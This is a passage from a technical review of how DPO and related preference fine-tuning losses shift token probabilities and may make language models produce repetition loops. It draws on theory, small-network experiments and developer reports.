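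Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a step of any size, that the target always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. They describe the rest as trends that depend on the shape of the distribution. If all tokens are equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly. They also simulated the update with 50 classes in place of a vocabulary. Pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to other likely classes. When they pushed down a class whose probability was about 0.00001, the most likely class rose sharply and even the next most likely classes lost most of their probability. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models have vocabularies many times larger.

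The push also does not weaken as its target becomes less likely, because the loss uses log-probabilities. A drop from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduces the log-probability as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01. Three steps of size 1 against D raise A from 0.70 to 0.80, then 0.89, then 0.95. After the third step, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would discard every token but A. Real fine-tuning takes much smaller steps, and DPO reduces their weight as a pair becomes well separated, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not its usual size.

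The derivation suggests that on-policy and off-policy pairs will behave differently. The model might never have generated an off-policy rejected answer, so that answer will often contain improbable tokens like D. An on-policy rejected answer was sampled from the model, so more of its tokens were likely ones, and lowering their probability flattens the distribution. This is a difference of degree, because a long sampled answer will usually contain some improbable tokens too.

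The same formula applies when the rejected answer is itself a loop, as in the training that reduced repetition in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*. Suppose the model can only continue the repetition or leave it. A step of size 1 against continuing lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.27, but only from 0.95 to 0.945. Such training should therefore act most strongly where a loop begins, before self-reinforcement has made each token nearly certain. In a rejected answer with hundreds of repeats, many of these small reductions add up across similar contexts, so the effect on loop persistence may not be negligible, though its size can't be determined from the formula alone.

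### When the two pushes cancel

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and *Unintentional Unalignment* argues that this undoes the squeeze. Suppose that the chosen token $w$ and the rejected token $l$ compete in the same context. The upward push changes each logit by $s(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - p_i)$ and the downward push changes it by $s(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=l])$. DPO gives both the same weight, so the terms in $p_i$ cancel exactly and leave

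$$\Delta z_i = s\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - \mathbf{1}[i=l]\big)$$

The chosen token's logit goes up, the rejected token's goes down, and the others don't change. In the example above, let B be the chosen token and D the rejected one. After one step of size 1, B rises from 0.20 to 0.41 and A falls from 0.70 to 0.52. Under the downward push alone, A had risen to 0.80 and B had fallen to 0.14.

The paper proves that when a model trains on one pair of single-token answers and its internal representation of the prompt is fixed, the chosen answer never loses probability. Likelihood displacement therefore cannot happen in the setting of Ren and Sutherland's derivation once the chosen answer is included, although they had offered squeezing as the explanation for it.

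The cancellation requires the two tokens to share a context, but the contexts in real pairs usually diverge early, so most tokens in a long answer come after the split. Suppose the prompt asks about a museum's hours, the chosen answer is "It opens at nine", and the rejected one is "It closes early today". Both answers share the context "It", so the cancellation holds for the next word, and "opens" goes up while "closes" goes down. From then on, the contexts differ. The only push after "It opens" is upward, on "at", and the only push after "It closes" is downward, on "early", so nothing opposes the squeeze there.

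How much one context affects another can be written down for a model in which only the last layer learns. Let $h_o$ be the vector of numbers, called the hidden embedding, with which the network represents a context $o$. Let $h^w_k$ and $p^w_k$ be the embedding and the predictions just before the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, with $h^l_k$ and $p^l_k$ for the rejected answer. With $e_v$ for the vector that has a 1 at token $v$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\eta$ for the learning rate multiplied by DPO's weight on the pair, the logits in context $o$ change by

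$$\Delta z(o) = \eta\sum_k \langle h_o, h^w_k\rangle\,(e_{w_k} - p^w_k) \;-\; \eta\sum_k \langle h_o, h^l_k\rangle\,(e_{l_k} - p^l_k)$$

The angle brackets denote inner products, which are large when two embeddings point the same way. Each training position therefore affects context $o$ in proportion to how similar the network's embeddings of the two contexts are.

The earlier results are special cases of this formula. If the two answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the predictions cancel. If $o$ resembles only positions in the rejected answer, only the squeeze acts. If every context had the same embedding, the model would make the same predictions everywhere and the update would depend only on word counts, which is the bag-of-words model. In that model, the predictions cancel only if the answers have equal length. When the rejected answer is longer, there are more downward pushes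 than upward ones, and a net squeeze remains.

Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel in identical contexts but say that squeezing "still dominates" when the contexts are dissimilar. They give no proof and leave the interaction to later work. The museum example shows why their claim is plausible for contexts inside the rejected answer. But the squeeze affects ordinary output only if it also spreads to text the model usually produces, because the model seldom writes an off-policy rejected answer, and does so even less often after training.

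The downward push from the rejected answer is likely to spread somewhat to other contexts. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports that in Llama-3-8B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings from different answers were positive. But the upward push from the chosen answer spreads in the same way. The net effect in a given context depends on whether that context is more like the chosen answer or the rejected one, and neither side has a general result on that.

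### The geometry of embeddings

Squeezing cannot explain why chosen answers lose probability even when both answers in a pair are single tokens. *Unintentional Unalignment* attributes this drop to training changing the hidden embeddings as well as the last layer. A token's logit is the inner product of the context's hidden embedding, $h$, and the token's unembedding vector, $W_v$. The analysis treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change directly, and follows the changes in the limit of very small steps.

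For a single pair of one-token answers, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, away from the rejected token's vector and toward the chosen one's. That changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For any third token $z$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for all such tokens. The ones that gain most are those whose vectors point most nearly in the direction $W_w - W_l$, however likely or unlikely they were to begin with.

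A two-dimensional example shows how training can raise the probability of a token with the opposite meaning. Suppose the first coordinate runs from negative to positive meaning, and the vectors are $(-2, 1)$ for "No", $(-3, 0)$ for "Never" and $(2, 1)$ for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $(1, 1)$. Moving one unit in each coordinate lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 3. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 2, as the loss requires. But because "Never" is more negative than "No", moving away from it also moves $h$ toward "Yes". The paper reports the same shift in a small model, OLMo-1B, trained on this preference.

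In this account, the chosen token does not always lose probability. Training also updates the last layer, which pushes "No" up directly, and the complete formula contains several terms that can only help the chosen token. The token loses probability when the geometry outweighs these effects, which is more likely when the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions, or when tokens that are already likely lie along $W_w - W_l$.

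For longer answers, the theory compares the hidden embedding at each position in the chosen answer with those at every position in the rejected answer. Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which measures how similar the model's prediction errors were at the two positions. If both answers contain the same unexpected word, for example, the errors are similar, and lowering the word's probability in one answer also lowers it in the other. The coefficients were mostly positive in the three models and two datasets tested, so the chosen answer should lose more probability the more its embeddings resemble those of the rejected answer. A similarity score based on this result can identify the pairs responsible for this drop. Fisch and colleagues reached much the same conclusion using a very different theoretical model, based on word counts.

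They agree less about where the probability goes. In the bag-of-words model, it always ends up on the tokens with the largest count difference. The embedding theory has a formula for how each answer's probability changes, but the signs of its terms depend on the answer, and *Unintentional Unalignment* acknowledges the difficulty of describing in general which answers gain. The theory also gives only the rate of change at one moment in training, so it cannot predict where probability will be after thousands of steps.

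One result in the paper, for datasets with many prompts and one-token answers, brings real networks closer to the bag-of-words model. Training on a pair from one prompt raises the chosen token and lowers the rejected one under every other prompt whose hidden embedding has a positive inner product with that of the first. In three models, all the inner products were positive among a set of prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. A token that is often chosen and seldom rejected therefore gains under many prompts at once, which could help explain how preference fine-tuning produces stock phrases. To produce loops, the token would also have to gain in contexts where it had just appeared, and no proof covers that case.

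### From a sharper distribution to a loop

Ren and Sutherland tentatively proposed the connection between DPO and loops. They write that squeezing probability into the top choice "might make the model keep generating repeated phrases", and later that it could reasonably explain the degenerate text that others had reported. Their argument has several steps, some better supported than others.

| Link | Status |
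|---|---|
| Pushing down an unlikely token makes the top choice in that context more likely | Proved by Ren and Sutherland, for a model in which only the last layer learns and no chosen answer pushes back |
| DPO makes top choices more likely in full networks | Measured by Ren and Sutherland, in contexts taken from the chosen answers |
| The sharpening extends to contexts where a passage has begun to repeat | Assumed |
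| The top choice in those contexts is usually the token that continues the repetition | Measured by Xu and colleagues, in a model without preference fine-tuning |
| Less escape mass makes a loop last longer | Proved, within the simplified account of generation by Lee and colleagues |
| DPO therefore makes whole outputs loop more often | Assumed |

If all the links held, the effect could be large. Suppose a model is already repeating itself, and the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.90, with alternatives at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. One training step of size 1 against the least likely alternative would raise the loop token's probability to 0.957. The chance of staying in the loop for twenty tokens would rise from 12% to 42%, even though training had pushed against a token that had almost nothing to do with the loop.

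The third link is the weakest because preference pairs seldom contain long verbatim repetition, so any effect on the contexts where escape mass matters has to spread from ordinary text. This spread might be considerable, since the contexts inside a loop still consist of ordinary words, but the models reviewed here range from no spread to complete spread.

The fourth link holds only once repetition is under way. Otherwise, the most likely token may be a sensible next word, and making it more likely does no harm. If it is the end-of-text token, the same squeeze would make the model stop more reliably. Whether sharpening encourages loops therefore depends on which token was already most likely.

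Ren and Sutherland give a little direct evidence about the final link. They print two degenerate replies and report that both ordinary DPO and a variant meant to weaken the squeeze produced such replies, the variant less often, but they give no counts. When they compared the models' replies to 1,000 prompts, they excluded the degenerate ones and still had nearly 1,000 comparisons, so degenerate replies were evidently uncommon at the sampling settings they used.

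The squeezing account makes a prediction that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A push against an unlikely token raises the top token's logit more than any other, so greedy decoding in that context still picks the same token. Squeezing alone should therefore leave greedy output unchanged and make sampled output more like it, much as a lower temperature would. Models usually loop more under greedy decoding than under sampling, so the rate of loops in sampled text would rise toward the rate the SFT model already showed under greedy decoding. DPO would then be exposing an existing tendency. If a DPO model loops more than its SFT version when both decode greedily, squeezing within each context cannot be the whole reason. Training must have changed which token ranks first, as it does in the bag-of-words model and can do when hidden embeddings move.

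## Training experiments that track where the probability goes

The theory doesn't determine which outputs gain probability when DPO makes the answers in its training data less likely. Researchers have tried to find out by pausing training at intervals and recording the probability that the model assigns to selected texts. These measurements confirm that likelihood displacement occurs in real networks, but they provide much less evidence about loops.

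### Fourteen kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland tracked the widest range of texts. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training data was 5,000 off-policy pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled up to 14 kinds of answer and tracked the log-probability of each. These included the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rewordings of both, chosen answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the chosen answer with its words in random order.

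Ren and Sutherland first ran SFT on the chosen answers, for comparison. The average log-probability of a chosen answer rose from about −130 to −90. The log-probability of its rewordings rose slightly and then fell, and that of the scrambled answers fell from the start. For a given prompt, the chosen answers to other training prompts also became more likely, even though the model had never seen them paired with it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT can teach a model to answer one question with facts from another.

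The results for DPO were very different. The probability of the chosen answers typically rose for a while and then fell. The probability of the rejected answers fell faster, so the gap kept widening, which lowers the loss. Rewordings of the chosen answers also lost probability, though more slowly than rewordings of the rejected ones. Since none of the rewordings appeared in the training data, the upward push on chosen answers and the downward push on rejected ones must both have spread to similar text. By the end, every kind of answer tracked had lost probability.

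In one set of runs, Ren and Sutherland gave a model zero, one or ten epochs (passes through the training data) of SFT before DPO, keeping the learning rate the same throughout. The more SFT the model had, the faster the tracked answers lost probability once DPO began. This fits the squeezing effect, which is stronger when the model's predictions are concentrated and the rejected answers are unlikely, because long SFT makes both true. The same DPO run can therefore have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the SFT model it starts from.

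### The greedy choice

When every tracked answer loses probability, other outputs must gain it. To find where it went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answer and added these up. Over eight epochs of DPO, the average total rose from −113 to −63, a larger rise than SFT had produced in the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves. In a 100-token answer, this would raise the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53.

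This is the best direct evidence that DPO sharpens a model's predictions, but the method could not have detected a loop because the model never continues from its own output. Suppose the chosen answer is "It opens at nine" and the model's first choice after "It" is "is". The method records the probability of "is", then moves on to the context "It opens". The contexts are all ordinary text, in which the top token typically has a probability of 0.53, leaving almost half the probability for other tokens. Loops persist in contexts where the next repeated token often has a probability above 0.9, and these experiments included no such contexts.

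The total also does not show whether the same tokens stayed on top. Ren and Sutherland picked the top token again at each measurement, so the total would have risen in the same way if DPO had replaced one top token with another. Squeezing predicts that the top tokens stay the same. Ren and Sutherland could have tested that prediction with data they already had by comparing the top tokens before and after DPO.

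They also estimated the total probability of all tokens other than the top one, and found that it changed faster under DPO than under SFT. This total is the closest thing in their experiments to escape mass, although ordinary text has no loop to escape from. The estimate is rough because some values were too small for the computer to represent, and they filled these in by linear extrapolation.

### One prompt and one word

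*Unintentional Unalignment* reduces the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model accepts or rejects in one word. Each model was trained for one epoch with SFT on the preferred words, then with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten such runs. An underscore stands for a leading space.

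| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | |
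| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The size of the fall in a preferred token's probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest fall in the table is one of the least harmful. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the notable gains went to other forms of the same word, so a user would see a different capital letter or an extra space. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell by less, but some of the gains went to "Yes", which reverses the answer.

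The movement of hidden embeddings can explain these falls in probability, but squeezing cannot. In Llama-3-8B, a token with a probability of 0.03 is very unlikely to have remained the top choice, so DPO almost certainly changed which token greedy decoding picks.

The falls were similar in models that skipped SFT and under IPO, another pairwise loss, so displacement requires neither the SFT stage nor the exact formula of DPO. The experiment covers only the first token of an answer. It shows that displacement can be almost total without a loop and that DPO can change the top choice in a real network, but not that the new top choice is ever a repeated word in longer text.

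### From one pair to a whole dataset

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, separated the effect of a pair on its own answers from the effect of pairs on one another. They began with a rule for a single training step, under which an answer becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the model currently predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. A chosen answer that appears in only one pair has won its only comparison, and the model's predicted chance of a win is always below 1, so by this rule the answer's probability should rise.

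When Kim and colleagues trained on one pair for one step, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers barely changed, as predicted. The only surprise was that an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen answers became less likely. The rule assumes that answers do not affect each other, so they attribute this drop to pairs with related answers changing each other's probabilities.

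The single-pair result seems to contradict the one-word experiments, where training on one prompt lowered the preferred token's probability in every run. The number of steps probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of one step, while the one-word experiments report the largest fall over a whole run. A token that starts at a probability of 0.99 also has almost no room to rise. In Ren and Sutherland's longer runs, the probability of chosen answers rose before it fell, so a measurement after one step and another after thousands could both be right.

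Under this rule, an answer that never appears in the preference data keeps its original probability, because it has no comparisons to win or lose. Kim and colleagues point out that if a model starts out performing badly on such answers, it will continue to do so. If answers did not affect each other, DPO on ordinary pairs would therefore leave any tendency to loop in the SFT model unchanged.

### A model with ten answers

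Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, followed this spread in a three-layer network small enough to track completely. Given one of four prompts, the network assigns a probability to each of ten possible answers. Each answer is a single item with no words in it. Four of the answers are each the best one for some prompt, four serve as rejected answers, and two never appear in the training pairs.

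In the main run, each of the eight trained answers started with a probability of 0.12. Over 2,000 epochs of DPO, the probabilities of the chosen answers rose, peaked and then declined. The probabilities of the rejected answers fell towards zero, and those of the two unseen answers increased. Yan and colleagues call this increase a dispersion effect and describe the probability as scattering at random among answers outside the data.

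Squeezing reduces escape mass, whereas dispersion would open more ways out of a loop, although many of them might lead to nonsense. The small network's starting probabilities give some indication of which is happening. In the main run, the eight trained answers started with 0.96 of the probability, which left only 0.02 for each unseen answer if they shared the rest equally. The unseen answers were the least likely and still gained probability, which squeezing would not predict.

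Yan and colleagues also simulated off-policy training by starting the trained answers at 0.02 instead of 0.12. When both chosen and rejected answers start at 0.02, the same arithmetic leaves 0.42 for each unseen answer. The unseen answers are then the model's top choices, so squeezing should raise their probability. Dispersion was weakest when both kinds of answer started at 0.12, where the best answer peaked at about 0.6. The comparison between on-policy and off-policy training therefore partly reflects how much probability the unseen answers started with, and the off-policy result cannot distinguish scattering from squeezing.

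To explain why the chosen answers eventually decline, Yan and colleagues compare how strongly the loss responds to the probability of each answer. Writing $\pi^+$ for the chosen answer's probability and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one's, they find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-}\bigg/\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen answer has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient lowering the rejected answer's probability is 500 times as large as the one raising the chosen answer's. They conclude that DPO gradually comes to only suppress rejected answers.

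The imbalance depends on measuring in probabilities, which weakens this argument. A change of 0.001 is tiny for an answer with probability 0.5 but very large for one with probability 0.001. The two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the pair separates, so the ratio does not show that the upward push has failed. The other part of the explanation, that the two answers fall together because they share many tokens, agrees with the other experiments.

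### On-policy and off-policy pairs in larger models

Yan and colleagues then tested the same four combinations on mathematics problems, using the 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model. For on-policy answers, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For off-policy answers, they used the dataset's own solution as the chosen answer and a solution by a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected one. GPT-4 scored the trained models' solutions from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

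| Training pairs | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Both answers on-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Only the rejected answer on-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Only the chosen answer on-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Both answers off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

In the squeezing account, off-policy rejected answers cause the damage, and the smaller model's results fit this well. Its score fell below its level before DPO in both cases where the rejected answers were off-policy, and in neither of the other cases. The larger model's results do not fit, because with the chosen and rejected answers both off-policy, it did better than before DPO and nearly as well as with both on-policy.

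Yan and colleagues report that the rejected answers' log-probability fell most slowly when both answers were on-policy, which supports their view that a rapid fall does harm. But the four sets of pairs also differ in quality and style, because textbook solutions are written differently from a model's own and weak models make different mistakes from strong ones. These differences could affect the scores as much as any shift of probability. The scores also do not separate loops from ordinary errors, because a solution that repeats one line to the length limit would lose marks, and so would a well-written solution with a wrong answer.

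The small network and the experiments by Ren and Sutherland may exaggerate the effects of normal training. As Yan and colleagues note, DPO usually runs for a single epoch, in which the model sees each pair only once or a few times. In the small network, the late decline in the probability of the chosen answers took hundreds of epochs, and the rise in the greedy choice's log-probability to −63 took eight. Still, a common word can appear in thousands of pairs, so training can change the same token's probability many times even within one epoch.

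### An unweighted push

The clearest loops in this literature come from the baseline that summarised a forum post about a relationship with little but the word "when". Rafailov and colleagues call it unlikelihood, and its update is close to DPO's. In DPO, the update for one pair is proportional to

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_l)-s(y_w))\big)$$

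where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the quantity that follows. The baseline instead uses

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \alpha\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, both losses push in the same direction on any given pair. The reference model affects the DPO update only through the weight $w$, so the weight and the constant $\beta$ are the whole difference.

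With the $\beta$ that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the weight falls to 0.08 once the gap between the two answers has grown by 5, and to 0.0006 once it has grown by 15. DPO then barely updates the model on that pair, while the baseline updates it as strongly as before. The baseline's loss also has no lower bound. A chosen answer that starts with a log-probability of −40 can gain at most 40, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit, and every fall reduces the loss.

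The baseline's only other published summary is of a post by a man who accidentally kicked an old woman at a funeral. The summary starts with a few words about an old woman tripping and then also repeats "when" to the end. At temperature 1, loops this long require very high probabilities. For an even chance of repeating a word 100 times in a row, a model must give it a probability of about 0.993 at every step.

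The relationship summary also contains the fragment "UB" a few times, and the model returns to "when" after it. The model occasionally left the loop but re-entered it immediately, so entering the loop must have been very likely, as well as staying in it. Two unrelated posts led to the same repeated word, which suggests that training had made "when" more likely in many contexts, much as the bag-of-words model would predict. Two examples cannot establish this, and Rafailov and colleagues do not report how often loops occurred, but they left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless.

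They did keep it in a simpler experiment, in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone, and ran it with four values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1. An unweighted push therefore does not ruin every model on every task. Its effect presumably depends on the length of training, the strength of the downward part and the difficulty of the task.

Rafailov and colleagues take the degenerate summaries as evidence that the weight DPO gives each pair matters. This is reasonable, but their default optimizer, RMSprop, complicates the explanation. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if the weight shrank equally for all pairs, RMSprop would largely cancel the change. In practice the weight shrinks most for pairs the model already separates well, and much of its benefit may come from giving the other pairs relatively more influence on the updates.

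Downward pushes also occur outside preference fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland discuss machine translation experiments by Choshen and colleagues (2020), who trained models by reinforcement learning on sampled translations. When rewards ran from 0 to 1, training only pushed the probability of translations up. When the same rewards were shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5, training also pushed the probability of poor translations down, and the models' predictions became more concentrated on their top tokens. This result independently supports the idea that downward pushes sharpen a model's predictions, but it does not concern repetition.

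Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that lowering an output's probability is not always harmful. Machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material, often depends on it, and they consider it useful there when it is well regulated. They also argue that PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers used before DPO, avoids large reductions in the probability of outputs that are already unlikely. If they are right, the danger comes from strongly lowering the probability of unlikely text for a long time, which the unlikelihood baseline does and DPO does only to a limited extent.

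### Signs of loops in the same runs

Likelihood displacement has now been observed in models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, under two pairwise losses, and with both single-token and longer answers. But none of these five works includes a loop rate among its main results, so we can't check whether the runs with the most displacement also looped the most. Ren and Sutherland come closest to allowing this comparison, but they report detailed log-probabilities without a count of degenerate replies.

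Some other results put a rough limit on how common loops were. GPT-4 rated the greedily decoded DPO summaries from Rafailov and colleagues above human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons. A summary that repeated one phrase to the length limit would almost certainly have lost, so at most about 39% can have looped, and the true figure is probably far lower. However, summaries are short, which leaves little room for a loop to develop.

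Yan and colleagues used DPO to train the larger Baichuan2 model to write poems with a fixed number of lines, and its score for the correct number rose from 0.75 to 0.93. This also suggests that the model did not often repeat lines without stopping, since that would have given its poems the wrong number of lines. Kim and colleagues applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in successive rounds, with chosen answers that improved each time. A reward model scored the outputs higher after each round, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

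Scores from other models are a poor substitute for counting repetitions, because they can miss or even reward milder repetition. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless its instructions asked it to consider concision. If a similar judge supplies the preference labels, a repetitive answer may be labeled as chosen, and DPO would then directly train the model to repeat itself, even without squeezing or displacement.

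In their dialogue experiments, Lai and colleagues came closer to combining the two kinds of measurement by recording both repetition and the probability of the end-of-text token after the same DPO training. But that probability alone does not show whether the chosen answers became less likely or which outputs became more likely.

Ren and Sutherland could have collected the missing data with a small addition to their method. Among the kinds of answer they tracked, they could have included a chosen answer whose last sentence repeats ten times, and recorded the probability of each copy separately. If the later copies became more probable during DPO, training would have made loops harder to leave. If their probability stayed level while the model's own output looped more often, DPO would have made loops easier to enter.

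## Loops observed in released and production models

Developers who train models for release have noticed loops after preference fine-tuning, but they usually describe them in a sentence or two and give no rate. Most measured rates come from models whose loops may not result from training with a pairwise loss, and some of these rates are very high.

### Developers' reports

In 2024, Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, each consisting of SFT followed by DPO. The model's chat format uses special tokens for the header that marks who is speaking and for the end of a message. Meta's engineers observed that when these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model could develop "tail repetition" or stop abruptly. They suspected a conflict in the loss, because the same tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer and training pushes their probability up and down at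 once. They therefore left these tokens out of the loss.

Based on DPO's update formula, such a conflict could do harm at the end token. A header that opens both answers follows the same prompt in each, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. The end token follows different text in each answer. Training raises its probability after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, and both changes can spread to other contexts in which an answer is complete. The model may then fail to stop when a new answer resembles the rejected ones and stop too soon when it resembles the chosen ones, so the same cause could produce both symptoms Meta saw.

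If the end token has a probability of 0.9 after a complete answer, lowering its logit by 3 relative to all other tokens cuts that probability to 0.31. The model will then usually keep writing after the answer is complete, and restating the last sentence is an easy way to continue. Loops would start more often, even if they were no more self-sustaining once started. Lai and colleagues' dialogue models fit this account, since DPO raised their repetition rate and made the end token less likely. But Meta offered its explanation as a hypothesis and did not publish loop rates with and without the special tokens.

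The developers of SimPO, the pairwise loss without a reference model, call the learning rate the most critical setting and warn that a large one, such as $10^{-5}$, can make a model write incoherent sentences or "completely repetitive responses". They recommend values between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and trained their own released models within that range. This advice comes from running the method many times, but they give no measurements to support it. The repetition may have little to do with preferences, since training steps that are too large can damage any network, and Hiraoka and Inui induced loops just by raising the activity of random neurons.

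Meta also used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO on Llama 3, so that rate is not harmful in every recipe. The two recipes differ in their loss and model size, which can determine whether the rate is safe.

The Hugging Face user BramVanroy (2024) reported a more severe failure in a model based on Mistral. Each training pair contained one answer by GPT-4 Turbo and one by a weaker model. After DPO, the model ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, but in use its answers often broke down into endless rows of slashes and asterisks after one or two tokens. One user replied that they had seen similar behaviour in Mistral 7B with a $\beta$ above 0.5, and also after too many epochs. BramVanroy had used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for a single epoch, so neither explanation fitted. In another reply, a user recommended a larger $\beta$, which strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

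The reported training loss of 0.021 supports the second reply. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the log-probability gap between the two answers, relative to the reference model, must have grown by at least 385 on average to produce this loss. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of about 39 would have been enough. The model had therefore moved a long way from its starting point, although part of the gap may reflect long answers, since the limit was 8,192 tokens. The pairs were also off-policy and very easy to tell apart, and under the squeezing account, such pairs should do the most harm.

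The cause remained unknown. BramVanroy cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value, dropped one of two datasets and shortened the maximum length, but the model still responded to some prompts with the same rows of symbols. Another user wondered whether a formatting error had put stray syntax into every chosen answer, which DPO would then have trained the model to produce. A third user had run DPO on Mistral several times without seeing the problem.

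### Repetition before and after DPO

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) provides the kind of comparison that these reports lack, on an unusual task. A language model must reconstruct a short text from a single vector of a model's internal activity, recorded while that model read the text. In the main comparison, Qwen3-4B reconstructed text from its own activity. The researchers first trained it with SFT, then sampled eight reconstructions of each text and scored them on how well another model could answer questions from them and how many names and numbers they preserved. The highest-scoring reconstruction became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

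The researchers allowed highly repetitive reconstructions to be rejected but not chosen, so if anything the pairs discouraged repetition. Yet the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.8% after SFT to 4.6% after one round of DPO, or from about 12 to about 72 of the 1,560 test texts. When the researchers instead gave the SFT model more SFT on the chosen answers alone, the rate was 0.6%. The increase therefore came from contrasting the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

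The amount of repetition also depended on how the researchers scored the candidates. With the same starting model and loss, seven mixtures of the scores for questions, names and numbers gave repetition rates from 1.2% to 7.4% after one round. An eighth run, which picked its pairs by a general measure of similarity to the source text, ended with no repetitive outputs. That run also left the quality of the reconstructions almost unchanged, so it may have avoided repetition only because it changed the model very little.

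Over up to six successive rounds of DPO, the reconstructions preserved more information but also became longer and more repetitive. The scoring method may explain part of the increase in repetition. Another model can still answer a question about a fact that a reconstruction states three times, so mild repetition does not lower the score. After four rounds, one model described a patient as having "symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of". This is much milder than a loop that runs to the length limit, though most of the source texts were only a sentence or two long. The problem was worse in a version built on Llama-3.1-8B. After DPO, about 13.4% of its reconstructions of Wikipedia passages were repetitive, and these accounted for about 70% of its losses on questions about detail.

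All these pairs were on-policy, so the result also weakens the idea that on-policy sampling protects a model from repetition. But the researchers did not track the probability of the chosen answers, so displacement, squeezing and a reward for wordiness all remain possible causes.

DPO usually reduces repetition when developers target it directly, but a poor training run can increase it. The repetition rate fell from 60% to 2% on one task in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, and from 57.3% to 6.1% in *DeLoop* (2026), which concerns software agents that repeat the same action. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read text one byte at a time. Before any post-training, 46% of its answers contained repeated eight-token sequences, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions. The developers built preference pairs with the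 most repetitive answers as the rejected ones, but a small run on 218 pairs made repetition worse.

After that run, the model ranked only 37.5% of the pairs correctly, worse than guessing, so it had evidently not learned the preference. The repetition may have come from 28 steps of unhelpful updates to a model that was already very prone to repeating itself. The developers advise against training on so few pairs. They have deleted the weights, so nobody can trace what went wrong.

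### Reasoning models on contest problems

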